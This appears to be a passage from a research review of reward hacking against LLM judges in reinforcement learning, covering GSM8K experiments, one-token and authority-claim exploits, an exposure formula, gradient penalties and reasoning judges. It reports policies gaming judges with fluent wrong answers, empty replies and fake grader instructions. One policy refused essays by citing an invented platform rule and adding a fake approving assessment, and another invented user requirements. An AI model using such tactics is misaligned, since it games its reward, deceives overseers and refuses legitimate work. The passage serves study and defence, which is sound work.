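Under the 3B Qwen judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. By then, at least 66% of its answers (0.91 − 0.25) were wrong but accepted. No combination improved its average accuracy by more than 0.04, about one standard error with 200 problems.

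Accuracy could also have stayed flat because the training recipe doesn't work, so Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy then gained 5.4 percentage points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), which means that the judges caused its failure to improve under them. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero. Because the recipe produced no detectable improvement in that policy within 150 steps even with a perfect reward, its flat accuracy under the 7B judge is little evidence about the judge. The steep falls in its accuracy under the weakest judges are stronger evidence against those judges, because its accuracy barely moved with the answer key as the reward.

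Accuracy on the training samples looked more encouraging, rising in 11 of the 12 combinations, for example from 0.24 to 0.39 for the smaller policy under the 3B judge. The policy samples its answers with some randomness during training. As this randomness decreased, its samples came to resemble the answer to which it already assigned the highest probability. Wang checked four of the rising combinations at step 50 and found that this effect explained most of the increase, while the most likely answers were not detectably better.

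### The accepted sum

One wrong solution that a judge accepted was for a problem asking how many pictures three people drew in total. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. At step 57, the larger policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 5 + 3 = 8 and Quincy drew 8 + 20 = 28, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge, the hardest to fool in the study, accepted this solution with a reward of 0.82 out of 1.

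A good answer would contain everything in this solution except the last number. If the other seven solutions in its group scored lower, GRPO would make the whole text more likely, including the wrong sum.

Wang and an AI agent read 220 answers that a judge had accepted but the program checking them against the answer key had marked wrong. The first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step, in 127 answers, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. Almost all 220 answers were fluent and confident. Length played no part in these hacks, because the wrong answers that fooled a judge were usually shorter than the ones that didn't. In a separate sample of 300 such answers, 17 were actually correct, and the program had misread them because another number followed the final answer. Twelve of those 17 came from the larger policy under the 7B judge, so the raw figures somewhat overstate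 how often that judge accepted wrong answers.

### Plausible and correct answers

A 7B model can add 5, 8 and 28, but Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a judge shown a finished solution and no reference answer rates how plausible the solution looks, without working out whether it is right.

Zhou tested this by having a model judge itself. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each GSM8K training problem and marked them. Zhou then trained it on pairs of answers, one it had accepted and one it had rejected, using direct preference optimization, which makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The prompt's rigid format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. On the 1,319 test problems, training raised the model's acceptance of its own answers from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

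The acceptance rate has two parts:

acceptance = accuracy × share of correct answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Before training, the acceptance rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651, or about 0.20 + 0.51, so most of the accepted answers were wrong. The judge already accepted 96% of correct answers, so the model could gain little more approval for them, and training raised the false-positive rate from 0.65 to 0.91. Since that rate cannot exceed 1, acceptance can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, and the risk is therefore greatest on tasks the model usually fails. When the model could reason at length and got 84% of a related set of problems right, acceptance exceeded accuracy by only 8.6 percentage points.

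Two further experiments help to identify the cause. When the answer key supplied the reward and nothing else changed, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's acceptance did not inflate. When a Gemma model was both policy and judge, three of five runs showed the hacking, although the runs differed only in random seed.

In Zhou's tests, judges from different families made many of the same mistakes. A Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge unanimously accepted 44% of the model's wrong answers before self-training and 55% afterwards. The rise was larger when the unanimous verdict was used as the reward. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and that of a larger Qwen judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%. Wang found less overlap. Wrong answers that fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge had little effect on a Llama judge, but those that fooled the 3B and 7B judges also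 fooled it to some extent. Perhaps a policy has to write errors that would convince more judges in order to get past a stronger one.

When the judge was asked to recompute the answer, its false-positive rate was still 72%. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing the two reduced the rate to 1.2%, even though the policy's solution was still visible. The judge could solve 93% of these problems, but seeing a candidate solution apparently stopped it from using that ability. GPT-4 had shown the same weakness in 2023. Zhou also trained against a stricter version of the judge, which solved each problem without seeing the policy's solution and accepted only a matching answer. It accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. This prevented the hacking, but the model's accuracy stayed flat.

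This remedy works only if the judge can do the task. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. That guarantee is strong if the judge fails 7% of the time, but useless if it fails most of the time. On programming problems, committing to a solution first slightly worsened the results of a judge with 1.7 billion parameters. Zhou's judge had a large advantage over the policy, which was the same model with its reasoning suppressed, so its results don't show that the remedy works when the policy is the better solver, as scalable oversight requires.

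### The judge's accuracy or its lead over the policy

Researchers disagree about whether a judge's vulnerability to hacking depends on the capability gap between judge and policy, or only on the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues argue that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, and found that an even weaker judge was hacked sooner. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, similarly model the chance of successful oversight as a function of both sides' capabilities. With a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, the estimated success rates in four oversight games ranged from 9% to 52%.

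If whether a judge is safe to train against depends on its accuracy, a developer could test it once and keep using it, but if it depends on the gap between the judge and the policy, a judge that is safe today will become unsafe as policies improve.

Weakening a judge cannot settle this, because it lowers the judge's accuracy and its standing relative to the policy at the same time. Wang therefore looked for combinations in which the two explanations make different predictions. He measured a judge's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Its lead over the policy was

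lead = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

0.5B policy, 3B judge: logit(0.844) − logit(0.33) ≈ 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.4

1.5B policy, 7B judge: logit(0.873) − logit(0.61) ≈ 1.93 − 0.45 ≈ 1.5

The gap explanation predicts that the 3B judge will last at least as long, because it has the larger lead, whereas the other explanation predicts that it will fail first, because it has the lower AUC.

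To compare them, Wang measured the rise in false acceptances as a share of the largest rise possible. The 3B judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and about 86% late in training, which is (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265), or 81% of the possible rise. The policy reached half of the possible rise after about 26 steps with the 3B judge and about 90 with the 7B judge. Half is a strict threshold for the 7B judge, since hacking levelled off at around 40% with that judge. At a threshold of 30%, the policy took 17 and 45 steps. A second pair of combinations, chosen in the same way, also went against the gap explanation.

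Across all twelve combinations, the policies fooled judges less when the judges had a higher AUC. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation with the judge's lead was −0.30, and its interval included zero. These results don't establish that the judge's accuracy is the better predictor, because the difference between the two correlations could also be zero. With only two policies, the lead is the judge's accuracy minus one of two constants, so the two measures largely rise and fall together. The twelve combinations also share the same few models, so they provide less information than twelve independent experiments.

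These results count against the idea that a judge with a bigger lead over its policy always lasts longer. They give almost no evidence about judges weaker than the policy, the case Kenton and colleagues studied. Only one of the eight judges was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did (58.5% against 61%).

The two explanations are also connected, because a judge's AUC depends on which policy wrote the answers. All four judges that marked both policies were less accurate on the larger policy's answers. The 1.5B Qwen judge's AUC, for instance, fell from 0.740 to 0.677. If that pattern continues with stronger policies, a developer would have to retest the judge on each new policy, even if accuracy is what matters. Parameter count can't replace that test, since the policy used up 37% of the room with a 7B Qwen judge but 85% with an OLMo judge of the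 same size.

### Judges that hold the answer key

Giving the judge the reference answer should remove most of these problems, since it then only has to check whether two answers match. Programs can also check this, but they reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) that widely used programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and that the problem was worse for stronger policies. When a small judge re-examined the answers the program had rejected, a seven-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the program alone.

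These judges can also accept replies that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained stock phrases that introduce a solution but no solution. The judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, kept marking them as matching the reference. Some judges also accepted bare punctuation. GPT-4o did so on up to 35% of the questions in one set. The most resistant commercial models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted such replies less than 1% of the time on average on a set of general questions, though more often on another set. Zhao and colleagues retrained two smaller judges with 20,000 extra examples of empty opening sentences, all marked as wrong. The judges' false-positive rates on the tested replies fell to nearly zero, and their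 ordinary accuracy did not suffer.

A judge with the reference answer can reject a fluent solution that ends in 31 when the correct answer is 41. That probably explains why the replies that still fool it hardly look like answers. It also means that accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well such a judge resists exploitation. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge with 1.5 billion parameters to verify answers. On the difficult cases that the program had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 rounds of training against it, the policy began to output single symbols or gibberish, and the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks for the same answers fell. The less accurate original judge was not exploited in the same training, although it also accepted many nonsense replies when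 the researchers tested it on them directly.

### Exposure

Why did the policy find the flaws in one judge and not in the other? Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that GRPO can reinforce only what the policy actually writes. They therefore multiply how often the policy produces a pattern before training by how often the judge accepts it:

exposure = answers per step × rate at which the policy produces the pattern × judge's false-positive rate on it

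The result is the number of rewarded uses of the pattern to expect per step at the start of training.

They tested the idea with 14 kinds of empty reply that earlier studies had found, including stray symbols, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, and fake instructions to the grader. Their policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote any of these by itself, so before reinforcement learning they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by empty replies. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and these shares were rotated across three versions of the policy so that every kind appeared at every share. They then trained for 300 steps, with 256 answers per step, against seven different judges, all of which were given the reference answer. A pattern counted as exploited once successful uses of it had risen by at least five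 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone predicted this pattern in 6 of the 12, and the policy's habits alone predicted it in 2.

A further run, with only two kinds of reply in the fine-tuning data, shows how the less accepted pattern can win. The judge accepted unsupported explanations of why the answer was correct on 90% of problems, and claims of expert authority on 61%. An audit of the judge alone would have flagged the explanations. But the fine-tuned policy produced them in only 0.59% of its answers, compared with 2.13% for the claims of authority:

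claims of authority: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewarded answers per step

unsupported explanations: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 rewarded answers per step

The policy exploited the claims of authority first, at step 60, and the explanations disappeared from its output. This was one of six runs in which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different patterns, and exposure gave the correct prediction in all six.

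Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation starts, because a pattern seems to need several hundred rewarded uses before it spreads. The main runs fit the formula ln(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln(exposure). For an exposure of 3.3, the formula predicts a start at about step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153. The actual start at step 60 was early but within that range.

It does not predict what happens afterwards. In a repeat of the experiment, the policy exploited claims of authority at step 50 and explanations at step 70, and by the end the explanations had replaced the claims of authority. Once most answers in a group use the first pattern, that pattern sets the group's average reward, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still earn a positive advantage. Patching a single flaw also achieves little. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had won an earlier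 run, the policy exploited a different one and needed only 10 to 20 more steps.

Exposure also explains the puzzle in the study by Huang and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies on hard problems against both the original judge and the fine-tuned judge from that study. The fine-tuned judge accepted the dangerous patterns more often, and all three policies exploited it. Only one policy exploited the original judge, in the only run against that judge where the highest exposure exceeded the level that exploitation seemed to require. Exploitation in these runs depended on the policy and the judge together, which neither side of the dispute about accuracy and capability gaps fully explains. Measuring exposure requires a list of patterns to count, and nobody has drawn one up for fluent solutions that contain a wrong step.

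### Hard problems and untouched policies

In the main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Among the runs with fine-tuned policies, it occurred in 12 of the 21 on hard problems and none of the 12 on easy problems, which the original policy had solved five to seven times in eight.

The judges accepted empty replies about 15% of the time on both hard and easy problems, but GRPO gave the accepted replies a larger advantage on the hard ones. There, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all answers early in training, so an accepted reply scored far above average and got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. Over many samples, a pattern also gains only if it is accepted more often than the average answer. A judge that accepts claims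 of authority 61% of the time gives them a large benefit where 20% of answers pass, and no benefit where 65% do. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation, but the result agrees with Zhou's finding that hacking concentrates where the policy usually fails.

Three control runs used the most vulnerable judge and hard problems, but their policy's fine-tuning data contained no empty replies. None showed any exploitation in 300 steps. The original policy had written a listed pattern in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Even if the judge accepted all of these, the exposure would be below 0.03, about 70 times lower than for any pattern the policy exploited first. Under the formula, exploitation would start after more than 10,000 steps, but this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data behind the formula.

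The controls don't show that ordinary training is safe. Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues planted nothing in their policies, which still found empty replies on their own. Huang and colleagues trained a larger model for longer, starting from a base model not yet trained to follow instructions. Lyu and colleagues also warn that larger policies may find patterns that nobody has listed.

### Steering training away from sharp peaks

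Most of these remedies change the judge. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change the training instead. They argue that a hacked reward often sits on a sharp peak. An odd arrangement of brackets may earn full marks from a confused judge, while a slightly different arrangement earns nothing. True quality rarely changes so abruptly. The gradient, which tells the training program how to alter the policy's parameters, tends to be large around such peaks, so their method subtracts a penalty for its size:

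objective = average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the program takes a small trial step, recalculates the gradient and uses the difference between the two gradients. This adds little training time, since generating the answers takes far longer than updating the policy.

Two policies were trained on GSM8K with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that saw the correct answer and gave marks from 1 to 5. Without a safeguard, the policies learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. The table shows their accuracy on the test problems alongside the results with a rule-based program as the reward.

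| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, penalty on KL divergence | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Program, no safeguard | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Program, gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The gradient penalty beat the usual penalty on KL divergence for both policies. It recovered most of the performance the larger policy had lost with the judge. Both policies still scored lower than with the rule-based reward, the larger by about eight points and the smaller by 15.

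The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, and it covers only sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge is wrong over a broad, flat region, the penalty could push the policy into it. They did not see this happen with bracket tricks and a judge that had the answer key. A judge without the key accepts fluent wrong solutions in many different wordings, so these look more like a flat region, and the method has not yet been tested in that setting.

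## Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can check a sum by working it out independently, as Zhou's stricter judge did, but this doesn't work for essays, because two good essays may have little in common. A developer can still use a reasoning judge, which writes an analysis, often hundreds of words long, before it gives a score. Developers hope the analysis will catch tricks that a non-reasoning judge, which scores immediately, would miss, and so leave the policy less to exploit.

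Tests on fixed answers mostly suggest that reasoning makes judges more reliable. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that switching on thinking made models more accurate and more resistant to a range of biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini less susceptible to several biases than judges that did not reason. But in *SLMJury* (2026), an instruction to be strict lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, a small model with a long reasoning budget, from 87.6% to 75.7%, because the model began to doubt correct answers.

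Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, examined what happens when a policy is trained to maximize a judge's scores, which these tests did not do.

### One gold judge and its imitators

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold-standard judge, and its scores defined a good answer throughout the study. They chose it partly because its written reasoning is accessible, and they avoided a Qwen model because the smaller judges would be Qwen models.

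gpt-oss-120b scored answers that various models had written to prompts from a public collection, which gave about 164,000 examples. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict only the number. The reasoning judges, which stopped at 8 billion parameters because of the cost, began by imitating the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores, a technique called distillation. They then practised with GRPO, using this reward:

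reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

The largest possible squared error on a scale from 0 to 9 is 81, so a judge that gave a 6 where the gold judge gave a 9 would earn 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89. The practice mainly fixed the judges' formatting, reducing malformed verdicts from 5–10% to under 1%.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B as policies against these judges. The reward was the judge's expected score, which distinguishes between answers more finely than a whole number. For example, if a judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 7 and 0.4 to 8, the reward is 7.4. During training, they had the training judge and gpt-oss-120b score each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

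Policies in a preliminary experiment had tried to manipulate their judges, so the judges' prompt marked where the answer began and ended. It also included an instruction to treat any answer crafted to obtain a high score as very poor.

### Non-reasoning judges

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum reward of 9, while their gold scores peaked and then fell, much as in the overoptimization curves of Gao and colleagues. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14B judge.

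Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty on KL divergence at four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, but the policy hacked the judge in a similar way each time. They tested this only with the 14B judge and Llama-3.1-8B as the policy.

### Refusals that scored nine

Training with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges appeared to solve the problem, at least going by the scores. The policies again earned nearly the maximum reward, but their gold scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. With the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7B parameters, the policies' gold scores peaked higher than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but still declined afterwards.

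The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge refused to write the essay about habits for success, citing a nonexistent platform rule against such essays. It then added text that looked like an outside assessment, which repeated the invented rule and praised the refusal as correct. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of this policy's answers and found the same tactic throughout.

gpt-oss-120b gave the refusal a 9. Its written reasoning treated the invented rule as real, concluded that the essay was forbidden, and approved of the answer for declining with a reason and offering alternatives. The reasoning was coherent, but its main premise came from the answer under assessment. Thinking for longer offers little protection if the judge never questions where such a premise came from.

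The researchers tried to fix the gold judge's prompt by changing its format, content and structure and adding rules aimed at this tactic, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. OpenAI had trained the model to resist instructions planted in a text and to prioritize instructions from more authoritative sources. That training may have helped the policy, since an invented platform rule imitates an authoritative instruction, but the study did not test this.

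### A high rank on a public benchmark

The tactic also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark with 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 difficult prompts, mostly about software and mathematics. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, which compares each answer with a baseline model's. The table gives win rates after the benchmark's style correction.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
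|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with 8B comparison judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with 4B scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 72.5% | 47.9% |

The policy that refused to write essays thus ranked above Gemini 2.5 in creative writing. The results include no score for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, so they don't show how much training improved the policy. For comparison, a 70-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3.1 family scored 36.4% in creative writing and 8.2% on the hard prompts.

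The correction for style raised the refusing policy's creative-writing score from 85.6% to 89.6%, so it did not expose the refusals. The policy trained with the comparison judge had scored 99.2% and 97.2% before the correction. It lost some of its advantage afterward but stayed close to o3.

That policy used a different tactic. In one example, the user asked for a short program that saves screenshots from a video. The policy wrote a program, then added detailed formatting requirements, presented them as the user's own, and met them. GPT-4.1 treated the requirements as genuine and marked down the competing answer for ignoring them.

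The example also shows that having the judge answer first can fail. Zhou nearly eliminated false acceptances in arithmetic by requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing. Arena-Hard's instructions for hard prompts contain a similar requirement, and GPT-4.1 followed it, but the answer it presented as its own was copied from the policy's program, including the invented formatting. Hiding the candidates until the judge had finished its own answer would probably have prevented this error.

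Judges can share weaknesses even before a model is trained against them. Zhou had two Qwen judges and one Gemma judge grade programs written by an ordinary Qwen model. All three accepted the same 16.4% of the wrong programs, about 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

### Agreement on fixed answers

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 fixed answers. On their scale, 100 means perfect agreement and about 0 means agreement no better than chance. The scores were poor predictors of what happened in training.

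| Judge | Agreement | Policy's gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | peaked, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria for each prompt | 89.72 | hacking as without criteria |
| 8B, reasoning distilled at high effort | 89.34 | rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning distilled at high effort | 85.94 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning distilled at medium effort | 85.99 | below high effort on average |
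| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 85.99 | hacking as with no reasoning |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.10 | hacking as with no reasoning |

The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4B distilled judge did, yet policies trained with it ended with much lower gold scores. When it was given marking criteria written by gpt-oss-120b, its agreement rose above that of every other judge in the table, but the policies still hacked it. Three judges had agreement between 85.94 and 85.99, and training with each produced a different result.

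The 738 test answers came from the same collection as the judges' training data, so they were ordinary answers, unlike those a policy writes after a thousand training steps. The test could not show how a judge would treat an invented rule, because that tactic emerged only while the policy was being trained.

Other researchers have also found that a judge's accuracy on fixed answers is an incomplete guide to its usefulness as a training reward. *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls benchmark accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores did not necessarily produce better policies, and that susceptibility to hacking mattered more. In the mathematics experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the accuracy of four judges was worse than chance at predicting which patterns a policy would exploit, scoring 0.379 where chance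 is 0.5.

Wang, by contrast, found that policies fooled judges less when the judges were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The results may differ because Wang tested the judges on answers from the policies about to train against them, and because those judges varied widely in ability, while the fine-tuned judges in the table differ by less than five points of agreement. A test on fixed answers may therefore be enough to reject a bad judge but too coarse to choose among good ones.

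### What distillation and effort changed

The judges without distillation also reasoned before scoring, but they had learned to do so only through rewards for matching the gold scores. The policies trained against them hacked them much as other policies had hacked the non-reasoning judges. Reasoning before scoring was therefore not enough to produce policies with high gold scores, and the judges also had to learn from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

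The amount of reasoning mattered too. The 8B judges trained on the low-, medium- and high-effort versions of gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before scoring, respectively. Policies trained with the low-effort judge earned high rewards sooner and hacked the reward more severely. The medium-effort judge led to better gold scores than the low-effort one, and the high-effort judge led to the best on average.

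Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning, rather than only its verdicts, can be critical. But the refusals suggest a less encouraging explanation. A judge that closely imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably acquires its weaknesses too, so a policy that learns to exploit the imitation also learns to exploit the original. Closer imitation would then raise the gold score by making the exploits transfer better. The experiments do not separate this effect from a real improvement in judgment.

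### Right verdicts for unsound reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges that reason before scoring, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. Each judge then supplied the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy's average score on separate tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. Those tests included mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, on which persuasive writing cannot inflate the score.

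To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues examined the judges' reasons for correct verdicts. When someone says their presentation went badly, a judge might rightly prefer a sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained by that judge would learn to use bullet points rather than show sympathy. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write reference explanations and check the judges' reasons against them. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

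Across the judges used in training, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policies, depending on the benchmark, while the share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly reasoned correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this difference seems to come from RRM-32B. For the six policies trained by other judges, the published averages give correlations on HelpSteer3 of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the share of correct, soundly reasoned verdicts. Accuracy ranked these closely related judges fairly well, but it did not indicate that training with RRM-32B would ruin the policy.

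Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. Such training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar decline, which reversed when sound reasons were rewarded as well. Worse reasoning may help explain why the judges without distillation did so badly in the Meta and Yale study, since their reward also depended only on the verdict. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the 14B judge only for verdicts that were both correct and soundly reasoned, the policy trained with it averaged 61.7 on the separate tests, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with a judge rewarded for correctness alone.

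gpt-oss-120b did poorly on this measure, with unsound reasons for 37.9% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. The figure for GPT-5 with thinking was 11.7%. The measure depends on Gemini 3 Pro's view of what a sound reason is, and it may penalize valid alternatives. Even so, it gives grounds for caution about a gold standard whose reasoning other judges learn to imitate.

### When the gold check is fooled too

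A gold judge normally reveals reward hacking because its scores stop rising while the training judge's scores keep rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which uses this signal, points out that a fixed bias in either judge cannot create or remove such a divergence. But a weakness that both judges share can hide the divergence, because the policy increasingly exploits it during training and both scores rise together. Liu and colleagues discovered the refusals by reading the answers, after the gold scores had indicated success.

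A stronger judge is therefore a reliable gold check only if its weaknesses differ from those of the training judge. Choosing one from another model family, as *Rubric Dropout* does, should help, though Zhou found that wrong answers can fool judges from several families. The Arena-Hard result does not show how far the tactics in the Meta and Yale study would transfer to judges from other families, because OpenAI developed both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. The benchmark also supports Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 because its results are more stable and easier to reproduce.

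The synthetic design made the comparison between judges fair, but it defined true quality by gpt-oss-120b's scores, with no systematic human ratings to check them. The slow rise in gold scores during the first several hundred steps might therefore reflect better answers, early versions of the exploit, or both. The detailed evidence of manipulation comes from Llama policies. The two Qwen policies did worse on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

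Developers who train a judge on human preferences usually have no written reasoning to distill, so they could not use the method that produced the highest gold scores. Using a reasoning model as the judge without fine-tuning is simpler, but when the researchers tried this with Qwen3-4B, the rewards it gave rose quickly while the gold scores improved only a little.

The study also kept all its judges frozen. Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on the adversarial answers that policies produce, updating the judges' prompts and criteria, and combining several judges. They did not test whether a judge updated this way would keep the policy from finding new exploits. The mathematics experiments by Lyu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it would, because blocking one exploit led the policy to another.

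## Judges that mark against a list of criteria

A single score for an essay or a piece of medical advice does not show what earned it. Many developers now use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the particular prompt, and have the judge decide whether each criterion holds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn these decisions into a reward as follows:

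reward = (Σ w × g over positive weights + Σ |w| × (1 − g) over negative weights) / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so an answer earns their weight by avoiding those faults.

Suppose a user asks why haemoglobin falls during pregnancy, and the rubric has three criteria:

- The answer states that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood (weight 5).
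- The answer advises the user to consult a healthcare provider (weight 2).
- The answer contains a medically incorrect statement (weight −3).

A correct explanation with no advice and no errors earns (5 + 0 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. The table compares it with two other answers.

| Answer | Careful judge | Judge lenient on first criterion | Careful judge, no criterion for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation, no advice | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
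| Vague remark about blood volume, advice | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Correct explanation, advice, one false claim | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

With a careful judge and the full rubric, the correct explanation scores highest. If the judge accepts any remark about blood volume as meeting the first criterion, the vague answer scores highest. If the rubric has no criterion for errors, the answer with a false claim scores highest, even though the judge makes no mistake. A better judge would fix the lenient marking but not the missing criterion.

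### The case for criteria

People can read and edit a list of criteria, whereas a judge that returns one overall score applies a standard that nobody has written down. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, add a statistical argument. Suppose each criterion favours the better of two answers slightly more often than chance. Mistakes on separate criteria then tend to cancel, and the upper limit on the chance of ranking the pair wrongly falls exponentially with the number of criteria. Overlapping criteria help less, because they go wrong together. Under their formula, m equally weighted and equally informative criteria whose errors have a correlation of ρ do the work of

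m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, twenty criteria are worth about four independent ones, and no list, however long, is worth more than five.

The argument fails if some criteria favour the worse answer. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o chose the better answer in 55.6% of pairs with no rubric, but in 42.9% when it used criteria it had written from the prompt alone. Seeing eight sample answers before writing the criteria raised the figure to 66.8%. Shen and colleagues reached 73.3% with a more elaborate procedure. It splits any criterion that more than two of the eight samples meet, discards criteria on which a weaker model's answers score higher than a stronger model's, and gives overlapping criteria less weight.

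These figures come from fixed answers, and policies in the Meta study still hacked a non-reasoning judge that had criteria for each prompt.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model using automatically generated rubrics. They did one run with a weak judge and one with a strong judge on each of two datasets, about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts, and kept everything else the same. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model of a kind that developers often use as a judge. The strong judge was gpt-oss-120b, which gave top marks to refusals in the Meta study.

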